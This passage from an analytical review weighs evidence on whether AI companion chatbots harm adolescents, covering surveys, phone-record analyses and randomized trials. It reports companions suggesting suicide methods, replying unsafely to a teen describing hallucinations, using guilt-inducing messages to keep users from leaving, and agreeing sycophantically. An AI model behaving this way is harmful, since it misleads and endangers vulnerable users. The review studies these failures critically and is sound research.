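But Sherman's participants believed that other teenagers had judged their photographs, whereas people who use a chatbot generally know that it is software. They may still respond to it as if it were a person, but the experiment on likes cannot show how strongly. Flannery's participants had no reason to think that anyone had judged them, because the smiles depended only on how fast they pressed a button. If a stock photograph of a smile counts as social reward, a warm message from a chatbot probably does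 too. However, a definition that broad gives little reason to expect a chatbot to affect a teenager the way friends do.

Research on peers who are present only electronically has had mixed results. Sherman and colleagues cite an experiment in which teenagers took more risks when peers observed them over an online connection. Defoe and colleagues describe two studies that used the same risk-taking task. Boys took more risks than girls in the first study, where real peers were present, but not in the second, which used electronic peers instead. Physical presence may therefore matter for some effects. These electronic peers represented other people, so the experiments do not compare a person with a machine.

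To test what makes praise rewarding, researchers could attribute the same compliment to a friend, a stranger or a chatbot. If only the friend's compliment produced a strong response, the response would depend on the relationship. If the friend's and the stranger's produced equally strong responses and the chatbot's did not, the response would depend on the compliment coming from a person. If all three produced equally strong responses, the words alone would be enough. Comparing only a chatbot's praise with a peer's would not separate the effect of the relationship from the effect of the praise coming from a person. Teenagers' ratings of different chatbot styles can show which style they prefer, but not whether praise from a chatbot affects them as praise from a friend does.

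A friend's approval might be special partly because it is scarce. In Sherman's experiment, the important result was the difference between many likes and few. If every photograph had received 45 likes, participants could not have learned from the number which photographs their peers preferred. Similarly, if a chatbot praises every poem its user writes, the user cannot tell from its praise whether the tenth poem is better than the other nine.

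Approval from peers can also bring invitations, protection from bullying or a better position in a group. Defoe and colleagues discuss an evolutionary theory in which boys take risks in front of other boys to build a reputation for toughness. On that account, an audience is rewarding partly because of what its members will think and do afterwards. A chatbot's admiration brings none of these benefits, and classmates who found out about it might think less of the teenager.

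Despite these differences, a teenager might value a chatbot's reliable praise because they get little approval from classmates. The chatbot is also available at two in the morning, replies within seconds and is unlikely to repeat a secret to classmates. But a teenager who returns to it for these reasons may be seeking comfort or safety from rejection. Experiments in which friends watch a teenager play a driving game were not designed to measure either.

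### Isolation and contact at a distance

Loneliness might make a chatbot's attention more rewarding at any age. *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning in human adolescents* (Tomova, Towner and colleagues, 2025) reports how time alone affected 40 people aged 16 to 19. After a baseline session, each participant spent two sessions of about three and three-quarter hours alone in a room. In one session they had no contact with anyone. In the other they could use their phones and computers freely, and on average they spent 47 per cent of the time interacting with people online, mostly messaging friends.

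Participants' loneliness rose by about 1.0 standard deviation in total isolation and 0.6 when they could use devices to contact people. Their positive feelings declined about equally in both sessions, so online contact did not protect their mood in the same way.

Afterwards, participants chose whether to press a button rapidly to earn points. They decided faster after total isolation than after isolation with devices, especially when the reward was large and came with pictures of people socializing. The more a participant's loneliness differed between the two sessions, the more their speed differed on these social trials. The same was not true of boredom, which makes it less likely that participants were just eager for something to do.

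Tomova and colleagues alternated the order of the two isolation sessions, so the comparison between them is fairly convincing. Comparisons with the baseline are weaker because it always came first and participants may have become faster with practice, although the researchers found no sign that session order explained the results. They excluded people who were already very lonely or had fewer than two close friends. Those people may be among the most likely to turn to an AI companion, and years of loneliness could affect them differently from one afternoon alone.

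The experiment suggests that written messages can relieve some loneliness, and that people who have had no contact become keener on social rewards. It does not show that a chatbot's messages would have the same effect, since participants were mostly talking to friends who knew them. It also included no adults. If lonely adults become just as eager for company, chatbots could be especially attractive to lonely people of any age, not to teenagers in particular.

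### Whether chatbots resemble slot machines

Flannery and colleagues repeat a common explanation of why social media is hard to stop using. Likes arrive unpredictably, as slot machine winnings do, and habits learned from unpredictable rewards are hard to break. The comparison is less obviously right for a chatbot that praises almost every message.

A standard model of learning shows the difference. Let V be the reward a person expects from sending a message and r the reward they receive, where 1 means praise and 0 means none. The gap between them, r − V, is the reward prediction error, or how surprising the result is. After each message, the person updates the expectation:

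V becomes V + 0.3(r − V)

The learning rate, 0.3, sets how far each new experience changes the expectation. Suppose V starts at 0 and the chatbot praises every message. The first compliment produces an error of 1, which raises V to 0.3. The second produces an error of 0.7, which raises V to 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.51. The table continues the calculation and also shows the errors for someone who learns half as fast.

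| Message | Expected reward before the reply (V) | Prediction error | Prediction error with a learning rate of 0.15 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

By the tenth message, the praise is almost entirely expected. If the chatbot instead praises half of the messages at random, the expected reward, V, settles around 0.5. Each compliment is then better than expected by about 0.5, and each reply without one is worse by about the same amount. These prediction errors continue for as long as the conversation does. In this respect, unpredictable likes are much more like a slot machine than constant praise is.

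However, constant praise can remain attractive after it stops being surprising. V stays close to 1, about twice its level when praise comes half the time, so a person who chooses the activity with the highest expected reward would still choose the chatbot. People return to a favourite song for years without being surprised by it. Frequent use of a companion is therefore not evidence that it rewards users unpredictably, as a slot machine does.

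The model does not explain well the other half of the slot-machine analogy, the persistence of the habit. If all praise stopped, V would fall by 30 per cent with each message, whether praise had been constant or occasional. The person who had always received praise would start from a higher value and so would continue to expect more. Yet habits learned from unpredictable rewards are usually harder to break. This is probably because people also try to work out whether the situation has changed, and a few cold replies clearly signal a change after constant praise but look like ordinary bad luck after occasional praise.

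The example also assumes that every compliment is equally rewarding. Praise that arrives no matter what a teenager writes might feel emptier over time, lowering r, while a bad day at school might make the same words more rewarding. Real conversations also vary in ways that a 0 or 1 cannot represent. A predictably kind chatbot can still surprise its user with a joke or a declaration of love.

Learning rates may also differ with age, but in the opposite direction to the one the argument about teenagers would suggest. *The Influence of Different Kinds of Incentives on Decision-Making and Cognitive Control* describes an experiment by Jones and others in which people aged 8 to 25 received positive social feedback 33, 66 or 100 per cent of the time. Adolescents learned more slowly from positive feedback than children or adults did. If the same were true of praise from chatbots, the last column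 of the table would describe teenagers better than adults. Teenagers would take longer to come to expect the praise, so it would surprise them for longer.

Isolation may have the opposite effect. Tomova and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the same model and estimated a 90 per cent probability that participants learned faster from positive social feedback after total isolation than at baseline. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the range of plausible values included no change.

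The calculation shows only that constant praise and unpredictable rewards should produce different patterns of surprise. It assumes a value for the chatbot's praise, so it cannot show how much a teenager enjoys that praise.

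## What has been measured in adolescents who use chatbots

SPARK, a review by psychologists at the University of North Carolina (UNC) for Hopelab, an American organisation concerned with young people's mental health, found that by the start of 2026 nobody had published a study of how AI affects the developing adolescent brain. Nor had anyone published a version of the experiments with friends looking on, Instagram likes or photographs of smiling teenagers in which the attention came from a chatbot.

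Hopelab gives the number of studies in the review as 82 in some places and 95 in another, without explaining the difference. The lower figure is safer to use because it is defined as the number of peer-reviewed empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025 whose participants had an average age between 10 and 20. Fewer than 15 per cent of the studies dealt with companionship, social development or mental health. That is at most 12 studies out of 82, or 14 out of 95, so the choice of figure matters little here. Most of the rest were about education. *A Systematic Literature Review of Generative AI Risks and Harms for Youth* (2026) also covers 95 articles but is a separate review. It too found that researchers rarely examine how risks develop over time.

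Hopelab also states more broadly that no published study had paired adolescents' exposure to AI with "neurobiological or longitudinal outcomes". The claim about longitudinal outcomes is too strong, at least if AI includes voice assistants. *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,843 Chinese pupils for about half a year and measured their depression and anxiety twice. The UNC team may have left this study out because its review concerned generative AI, which produces new text or images.

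The evidence had changed little by September 2026, when Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, described it as still mostly cross-sectional, meaning that researchers had measured each person only once. The only longitudinal study of adolescents they describe in their discussion of mood and anxiety is the Chinese one. More are on the way, including a long-term study of digital risks by Anne Maheux, one of the psychologists who led SPARK (UNC's *Ask a Professor*, 2025).

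### How many teenagers use AI companions

Estimates of how many adolescents use AI companions range from a few per cent to about three-quarters, largely because researchers count different things. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which roughly three-quarters of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion. The survey used a broad definition that included teenagers who had used ChatGPT to talk about their day, share feelings or act out a social situation, even if they had tried it only once out of curiosity.

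Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17. Among those who used AI, 37 per cent had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The share ranged from 29 per cent of 9- to 12-year-olds to 48 per cent of 16- and 17-year-olds. A quarter of the children who had done this said they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people did. But only 5 per cent of all the children surveyed said they would turn first to a chatbot with such problems. Most chose a trusted adult, and about a third chose a friend.

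The RAND Corporation surveyed people aged 12 to 21 on whether they had sought help from a chatbot when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed (reported in The Washington Times, 2026). The share who said yes rose from 13.1 to 19.2 per cent in a year. This is good evidence of fast growth, but the sample mixes schoolchildren with young adults.

Phone records can be used to check what people report in surveys. Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth*, analysed records from 6,488 children aged 4 to 17 whose parents had installed Aura, a commercial monitoring app. Between September 2024 and April 2025, 50 per cent of those aged 15 to 17 used a generative AI app at least once, as did 42 per cent of those aged 13 and 14 and 20 per cent of those aged 10 to 12.

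ChatGPT was by far the most popular app. Seven of the 17 apps with at least ten users were marketed for companionship, and their user counts add up to 423. Even if these were 423 different teenagers, they would make up only one in eight of the teenagers in the sample.

| Source | Who | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | Ages 13–17 | Ever used a companion, including a general chatbot used as one | about 75% |
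| Common Sense Media, 2026 | AI users aged 9–17 | Ever discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% |
| RAND, in The Washington Times | Ages 12–21 | Sought a chatbot's help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| Maheux and colleagues | Ages 13–17, Aura users | Typed into one of seven companionship apps | at most 12.5% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | Ages 9–17 | Would turn to a chatbot first with feelings or problems | 5% |

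These figures are consistent because many adolescents have tried a chatbot as a friend but few prefer one to people. The figures nearer the bottom of the table are probably more relevant to an argument about craving, since a teenager asking ChatGPT once for advice about a quarrel is little evidence of a craving.

### What the phone records add

Among children in the Aura records who used AI, the median use was 0.18 minutes a day, or about 11 seconds. The mean was 2.37 minutes because a few children used it far more than the rest, and the heaviest user averaged nearly three hours a day. If companions do serious harm, it may be concentrated among these few heavy users, and a study of average use could easily miss it.

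The records understate use because they exclude websites and spoken conversations. They also mostly capture time spent typing, so they may leave out much of the time a child spends reading replies. Parents who pay for a monitoring app may also supervise their children more closely than other parents do. Five of the eight researchers worked for Aura, which is less of a concern for a count of minutes than it would be for a conclusion about harm.

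Nagata and colleagues write that about a third of young people aged 4 to 17 report using generative AI every day. They appear to have misread these records, in which about a third had used it at least once in seven months. In the Common Sense Media survey, 24 per cent of children used some form of AI daily, but the survey counted the AI summaries above search results as AI use.

*How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a second analysis of Aura data, examined the messages that 3,363 young people sent to 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. Maheux and her team treated everything one person typed into one app on one day as a single record, and had a language model label the themes in the resulting 42,355 records. On a test set of 360 records, the model's labels agreed substantially with those of human coders.

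About 62 per cent of the records involved using AI as a tool, for instance to solve a problem or look something up. Sexual role-play appeared in 15 per cent, romantic role-play in 8 per cent and friendly conversation in 6 per cent. Requests for support with sadness, anxiety or loneliness appeared in only 3 per cent. Violence appeared in 15 per cent, but even a single punch in an invented story counted as violence.

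In these records, sexual role-play was about five times as common as lonely teenagers confiding in a chatbot, the situation usually described by psychologists who worry about companions. Roughly one in six users (544) engaged in sexual role-play, on an average of about 12 days each. Sexual and romantic role-play and violence were relatively more common among the younger users, which is a reason for concern regardless of how the striatum responds.

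The researchers could see only the children's messages, so they could not measure flattery and constant agreement in the chatbots' replies, the focus of Prinstein's argument. Neither analysis measured well-being.

### Reports of harm

According to Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 60.2 per cent had used a conversational chatbot. The survey asked about 13 kinds of harmful or unsafe experience with chatbots, and 47.1 per cent reported at least one.

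The university's announcement describes the 47.1 per cent first as a share of users and later as a share of all the teenagers surveyed. The first reading would mean that about 28 per cent of all the teenagers surveyed had had such an experience (0.471 × 0.602), while the second would mean that 78 per cent of users had (0.471 / 0.602). The first is more likely, and *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) also gives the figure as a share of users.

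The experiences varied in seriousness. About 32 per cent said a chatbot had asked for personal information that made them uncomfortable, and 23 per cent said they had felt manipulated or pressured. Between 13 and 19 per cent said a chatbot had encouraged behaviour with real consequences, including illegal acts, risky activities and self-harm. Encouragement of self-harm would be alarming even if the true figure were a tenth as high. But the survey relied on teenagers' accounts, without transcripts to confirm them, and a bad experience does not necessarily cause lasting harm.

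Thirteen-year-olds reported several of these experiences more often than older teenagers did, though the age groups did not differ meaningfully in whether they used chatbots. This comparison within adolescence fits the reward argument poorly. In the questionnaire studies, sensation seeking is still rising at 13 and peaks between 15 and 19, so harm that increases with reward sensitivity should rise too. Weak self-control or inexperience would explain a high rate at 13 more easily.

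The age difference may also have come partly from careless or joking answers by the youngest teenagers. Boys reported every reason for using chatbots and many of the harms more often than girls did, and heterosexual teenagers reported many of the harms more often than others, which surprised the researchers. When one group scores higher on so many questions at once, a few careless or joking answers can account for some of the gap.

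The survey included no adults and measured nothing about the brain. Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI* nonetheless reprinted the announcement under a picture of a child and a brain, with a caption about the "intense psychological influence" of chatbots on "developing adolescent brains".

### An experiment on how a chatbot talks

Kim and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on how children respond to a chatbot's manner. They recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, and registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Each child read two conversations in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The conversations were 175 and 179 words long, and the researchers randomized their order.

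In the relational version, the chatbot talked like a friend, telling the student that it cared, was proud of them and would always be there to listen. In the transparent version, it mentioned that AI has no feelings, referred to what many students experience and suggested that the student calmly tell the group how being overlooked had felt. Both versions encouraged the student to speak up.

The children rated each chatbot from 1 to 5:

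| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |

The difference in emotional closeness is about 0.6 standard deviations, a substantial effect for a text that takes a minute to read. The same children read both conversations in random order, so the difference must come from the conversations themselves. It is less certain which part of them caused it, because the relational chatbot was both warmer and less open about being a machine, and the two students' lines also differed.

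Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found both styles similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Yet that difference is larger than the one in trust, which was significant. The published averages and spreads imply that a simple comparison of the two helpfulness ratings would be clearly significant, however closely the ratings were correlated. The discrepancy probably comes from how the researchers adjusted for age and other characteristics. This matters for design because Kim and colleagues suggest that reminding users that a chatbot is a machine could reduce attachment without making it seem less useful, but the children in their study rated the transparent version as somewhat less helpful.

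When asked which chatbot they would rather use, 67 per cent of the children chose the relational one and 14 per cent the transparent one, while 19 per cent rated them equally good. These figures leave out 27 children who wanted to talk to neither and four who were unsure. Among parents, 53 per cent preferred the relational style and 29 per cent the transparent one.

According to Kim and colleagues' account of their aims, the children chose for themselves and the parents chose for their child. (One passage about the procedure suggests that everyone chose for their own use, but this may be loose wording.) The parents' choices therefore don't show that adults are less susceptible to a warm chatbot. A mother might enjoy the relational style herself and still want something more businesslike for her 12-year-old. Even so, most parents preferred the warm version.

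To learn whether children are more susceptible, researchers would have to subtract the adult difference in closeness from the children's 0.79. The data for a first comparison may already exist, because the parents rated both chatbots on the same scales, although Kim and colleagues analysed only the children's ratings. The comparison would be rough, since a story about a school project is bound to mean more to a 13-year-old than to a parent.

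The experiment also did not measure harm. The children read someone else's conversation once, and nobody knows whether those who felt closest to the relational chatbot would have used it more or come to depend on it. Within the sample, age had no clear relationship with how human the chatbot seemed to them. Younger children trusted the relational chatbot slightly more, but they also liked the transparent one slightly more, which suggests that they gave higher ratings overall.

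Kim and colleagues also report that the relational style appealed most to vulnerable children. Children who chose it had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, than those who chose the transparent style or liked both equally. These children also reported more stress and anxiety than those who chose the transparent style. But they were about as anxious as other children, with an average anxiety score of 51.3 on a scale where a reference population averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Those who chose the transparent style, only about 35 children, were less anxious than average, with a score of 44.9. Depression did not differ significantly between the groups.

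### Whether unhappy teenagers seek out chatbots

In the 2026 Common Sense Media survey, 54 per cent of children who used AI daily said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 per cent of those who used it less than once a month or never. Lonely children turning to AI for company could explain this gap just as well as AI use making children lonely.

Combining the loneliness rates with the number of children at each level of use shows that about 29 per cent of the lonely children used AI daily, compared with 20 per cent of the others. This is the same association as the higher rate of loneliness among daily users, and it does not indicate whether AI use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to AI use. Older teenagers also use AI more than younger children do, and if they are lonelier too, some of the association would appear even if AI use and loneliness had no influence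 on each other. Common Sense Media acknowledges that its survey cannot settle the direction of any effect.

The survey contains hints that lonely children look to AI for support. Among AI users who felt lonely at least sometimes, 45 per cent had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31 per cent of those who rarely or never felt lonely. Children who were often lonely were also more likely to say they would turn to a chatbot first (14 per cent compared with 3 per cent). But some of these children might have become lonely because they talked to AI instead of making friends.

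Reverse causation is more plausible when the trouble clearly came before the chatbot use. Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids’ response to online harm* (2026) reports that, in a survey of more than 1,000 American children aged 9 to 17, those who had experienced an online sexual interaction were twice as likely to seek help from a chatbot as those who had been bullied online. In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, adolescents who reported more emotional abuse also reported greater dependence on AI. A chatbot is unlikely to have caused the abuse, but abuse could both cause distress and lead adolescents to seek a listener who doesn't judge.

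None of this shows that chatbots are safe for unhappy teenagers. A 14-year-old might seek out a companion because she is lonely, and using it might then make her lonelier or make her feel better. Selection explains why users differ from non-users at the start, but not what happens to them afterwards.

It can also create a false impression of a special developmental risk. Suppose that 30 per cent of teenagers and 30 per cent of adults are lonely, and that companions have no effect on anyone. Among teenagers, 60 per cent of the lonely use a companion and 20 per cent of the rest do. Among adults, the figures are 30 and 20 per cent. A survey would then find the following:

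| | Lonely among users | Lonely among non-users | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Teenagers | 56% | 18% | 39 points |
| Adults | 39% | 27% | 12 points |

The gap is more than three times as large in teenagers, so a researcher might report a strong age-by-exposure interaction. That interaction would mean only that lonely teenagers are more willing than lonely adults to try an AI companion. Adding adults to the existing surveys would therefore not be enough.

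### Following the same pupils for half a year

To separate the two directions of causation, researchers must either assign people to different chatbots or measure the same people more than once. Kim and colleagues did the first, but measured only children's impressions of a short text, and the longer randomized trials have involved adults. Of the studies of adolescents' mental health described here, only Huang and colleagues' measured the same people more than once.

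The pupils were 13 years old on average and answered questionnaires in the spring and autumn of 2022. Five questions adapted from smartphone addiction scales measured dependence on AI, including one on whether pupils had tried to spend less time on AI and failed. Standard questionnaires measured depression and anxiety.

The researchers used a cross-lagged model, which predicts each autumn score from both spring scores:

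Dependence in autumn = a × dependence in spring + b × depression in spring

Depression in autumn = c × depression in spring + d × dependence in spring

With a and c included, the model compares pupils who started at the same level. If distress leads to dependence, b should be positive, because among pupils who were equally dependent in spring, the more depressed should be more dependent by autumn. If dependence leads to distress, d should be positive.

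Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of depression on later AI dependence at 0.104. They estimated the reverse effect at 0.018, which was not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.188). A pupil whose depression score was one standard deviation higher in spring was about a tenth of a standard deviation more dependent on AI in autumn than a classmate who had been equally dependent in spring. The results for anxiety were similar, at 0.078 and 0.018. Pupils who were depressed or anxious became more inclined to use AI to escape their problems or avoid being alone, and those motives predicted dependence, while using AI for entertainment or information did not.

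This is the best available evidence that distress comes first, but it doesn't rule out harm. The reported p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for d of roughly −0.01 to 0.045. Huang and colleagues use benchmarks that count anything from 0.03 to 0.07 as a small effect, so a small harmful effect remains possible. A harmful effect in a minority of pupils could also be undetectable in the average.

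The measure of dependence has weaknesses too. Pupils answered five questions on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and the researchers counted anyone who averaged more than 2 as dependent. A pupil who answered 2 four times and 3 once would qualify. The share of pupils counted as dependent rose from 17 to 24 per cent in half a year, but this rise was probably less dramatic than it sounds. One of the questions asked whether pupils felt anxious and upset when they could not use AI. Anxious pupils may be more likely to agree with that however they use AI, which would inflate the link from anxiety to dependence.

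With only two rounds of data, the model also cannot reliably separate changes within a pupil from lasting differences between pupils. If some pupils were always both unhappier and more reliant on technology than their classmates, part of that difference can appear in the results as an effect of unhappiness on reliance, or the reverse.

These results are hard to apply to companions, mainly because of what "AI" meant to the pupils. The questionnaire's examples of AI began with voice assistants such as Siri. They also included ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, months after the first round, so either the dates or the published wording must be wrong. If the dates are right, few of the pupils can have used anything like a current companion. An assistant that sets alarms and plays songs gives little praise and holds no long conversations, so its failure to cause depression is weak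 evidence about products that often praise users and talk with them at length.

Nagata and colleagues nonetheless conclude that, across studies, symptoms predict later AI use more consistently than AI use predicts symptoms, but they cite only Huang's study for this. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* measured students three times and found that those who depended more on AI were less inclined to avoid unpleasant thoughts and feelings, which in turn predicted slightly less anxiety later. The researchers had not expected this and warn against treating dependence as protective. Their dependence scale included worries about being replaced by AI and pressure to keep up with others, which have little to do with confiding in a companion.

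## Routes to harm that do not depend on adolescent reward

A chatbot could harm a teenager whose brain is no more sensitive to approval than an adult's. It might answer a suicidal message badly, agree with a mistaken belief, make its user feel guilty for logging off, take the place of friends, or convince a lonely person that it cares. These harms could also happen to adults, who were the participants in the longer randomized trials. Those trials provide the best evidence of how large some of the harms are, but they cannot show whether teenagers fare worse.

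### Unsafe replies

A chatbot sometimes needs to stop or change course, for instance when a user mentions suicide, seems to be losing touch with reality, or starts a sexual role-play while claiming to be 14. If it carries on as though nothing were wrong, its replies can harm the user whether or not the user craves its attention.

In the tests that Vasan helped Common Sense Media run, a researcher posing as a teenage girl told a companion that she was hearing voices and thinking of going out into the middle of the woods. The companion replied that this sounded like an adventure, according to Stanford University. Another tester posed as a teenage boy and said he was attracted to "young boys". The companion hesitated but willingly continued the conversation. The testers found such failures even where the terms of service restricted the product to adults.

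These tests are good evidence that the safeguards were inadequate, but they do not measure how often the safeguards fail. The testers were looking for bad replies, and a determined tester can produce failures that are rare in ordinary use. They also posed only as teenagers, so the tests do not show whether adults sending the same messages would have got safer replies. Nowatzki, who was 46, evidently did not get safer replies, since his companion suggested methods of suicide.

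De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm. He also cites a survey in which 3 per cent of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves, though the survey could not include anyone who had died. Both findings may be right, since an app can comfort many people and fail others badly.

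Sexual content is the clearest case for treating minors differently from adults, and it does not depend on the size of any psychological effect. An adult may choose sexual role-play with a chatbot, but most people would think it wrong for a company to offer it to a 13-year-old, even if she showed no distress afterwards.

### Excessive agreement

People often tell someone else about a worry to find out whether it is reasonable. A chatbot that agrees with almost everything cannot help them find out, though it can seem to.

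Suppose Ella thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her friends are avoiding her. A sensible confidant would agree with her 80 per cent of the time if she were right and 30 per cent of the time if she were wrong. If the confidant agrees, Ella should raise her estimate to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.80

Now suppose she asks a chatbot that agrees 95 per cent of the time whether she is right or wrong. Its agreement is no evidence either way, so her estimate should stay at 60 per cent. But if she gives its agreement the same weight as the sensible confidant's, one conversation will raise her estimate to 80 per cent, a second to 91 and a third to 97. She might then stop answering her friends' messages, and they might really start to avoid her.

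Ella has misjudged how readily the chatbot agrees, a mistake that has nothing to do with reward and that a person of any age could make. Experience ought to help, but it may not be enough. Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), in *CoMPASS*, describe a mathematical model by Chandra and others in which sustained agreement can lead even an ideally rational user into delusion, and warning the user is not enough to prevent it. If the model is right, the danger does not require an immature brain. But it is a model, not a study of people, and the trials described below did not vary how readily the chatbot agreed, so they cannot show how much harm agreement does to adults, let alone to teenagers.

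Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and her colleagues argue that teenagers who get immediate and constant validation from a chatbot may come to expect it from friends and partners, according to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows*. Unlike an adult who has had several relationships, a 14-year-old may have nothing to compare the chatbot with. This is plausible, but Ha and her colleagues present it as a concern, not a result. The argument is also about inexperience, so if it is correct, a 25-year-old who has never had a partner should be at risk too.

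### Messages that discourage leaving

De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotionally manipulative messages when users tried to end a conversation. One companion wrote, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Another described its character grabbing the user's wrist. In a sample of the general population, such tactics significantly increased engagement.

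De Freitas's explanation differs from the argument about craving. Psychologists distinguish the desire to receive comfort from the desire to give it to someone who seems distressed. A companion that acts hurt when its user says goodbye appeals to both, so the user may stay because leaving feels unkind, even if staying is no longer enjoyable. He predicts that these messages will work better on people already attached to the companion, and that guilt and a sense of responsibility will help explain why some users replace human contact with a chatbot.

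He suggests that adolescents may be particularly vulnerable because their social sensitivity outpaces their impulse control. This repeats the imbalance argument, so it adds no independent evidence of a special risk. He suggests that elderly people who have lost family or pets and have fewer others to care for may also be particularly vulnerable. Nobody seems to have compared how the two groups respond to a companion's reproaches.

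Prolonging a conversation is also different from forming a habit, which Guingrich and Graziano (2025) tested directly in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 adults, aged 18 to 72, either to chat with Replika or to play the *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 people completed the trial.

Four weeks after the trial ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Forty of the word-game players (62 per cent) had continued after the trial, compared with 14 of the Replika users (22 per cent). At the time of the survey, 26 of the word-game players (40 per cent) said they were still playing, and six of the Replika users (9 per cent) said they were still using it.

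For the average adult, a companion seems to be less habit-forming than a crossword. The comparison is demanding because the games offer a new puzzle every day and people enjoy discussing them with friends. The participants also had not chosen Replika themselves. Most people who try gambling do not become addicted either, so researchers may learn more about the risk from the six who kept using Replika than from the 51 who stopped at once.

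### Mistaking a chatbot for someone who cares

An AI companion may tell a user that it loves her and will always be there. If she comes to feel that it means this, she may confide in it instead of in someone who could act on what she says. The chatbot will not notice that she has stopped eating or drive her to a doctor. The company that runs it can also change the chatbot's personality overnight.

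A user doesn't have to hold a false belief for this to happen. Vasan says that young people know companions are a fantasy, but the companions "really feel like friends". In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, some participants even attributed human qualities to the word games.

Participants who most wanted company at the start of that trial later saw Replika as more human (a correlation of 0.40), whereas loneliness at the start made almost no difference (0.03). Those who saw it as more human also reported that it affected their relationships with other people more (0.52). Guingrich and Graziano suggest this may be cause for concern. But the same participants tended to describe the effect as good (correlations between 0.61 and 0.71), and their scores on a separate social health questionnaire showed no corresponding change. Seeing the chatbot as more human seems to have made people think it mattered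 more, with no sign that it harmed them over three weeks.

The harm may come later, when the companion changes. De Freitas describes a study of Reddit posts written before and after Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. After the removal, users' posts became sadder and contained more language suggesting poor mental health. Their reaction resembled loss more than users' reaction did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-5. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet.

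Singh and colleagues tested whether eight chatbots, all available free to consumers in April 2026, encourage this kind of attachment. They had a language model play four adult users, including a student and a recently widowed retiree, who became increasingly attached to a chatbot over as many as 12 exchanges. The same model scored the replies. Six of the chatbots encouraged attachment significantly more when the user treated them as human, affectionate and indispensable than in ordinary conversations. When a different model scored the same replies, 10 of the 24 planned comparisons led to the opposite conclusion, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

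Singh and colleagues decided against including a minor among the users because they did not want to score a chatbot's behaviour towards a minor by a different standard. Other evidence on age is thin. Kim and colleagues published ratings of closeness for children but not for their parents. In one of Guingrich and Graziano's exploratory analyses, older adults saw Replika as slightly more human than younger adults did, but age was not a useful predictor in a more cautious analysis of the same data.

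### Less time with people

A companion could also do harm by replacing human contact, which researchers call displacement. It might take up time that a user would otherwise spend with friends, or provide enough company that seeing them feels less urgent. It could also encourage human contact, since someone who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot may be more prepared to have it with a person. Four randomized trials with adults bear on this question, and their results at first appear to conflict.

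*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 981 people. According to Guingrich and Graziano, participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, using text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The researchers also varied whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

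Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. The amount of use was not randomly assigned, so the reason may be that unhappy people used the chatbot more. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial also cannot show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial compared people who used Replika with people who played word games and had no chatbot to talk to. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. After a week, the Replika users expressed a stronger desire for company than the others (1.95 compared with 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 5). The difference was similar after two weeks but was no longer significant by the end of the trial. This counts against the idea that a companion satisfies the desire for company, although it might also mean that talking to Replika reminded people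 of what they lacked. With 155 people, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial led by the University of British Columbia in which 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

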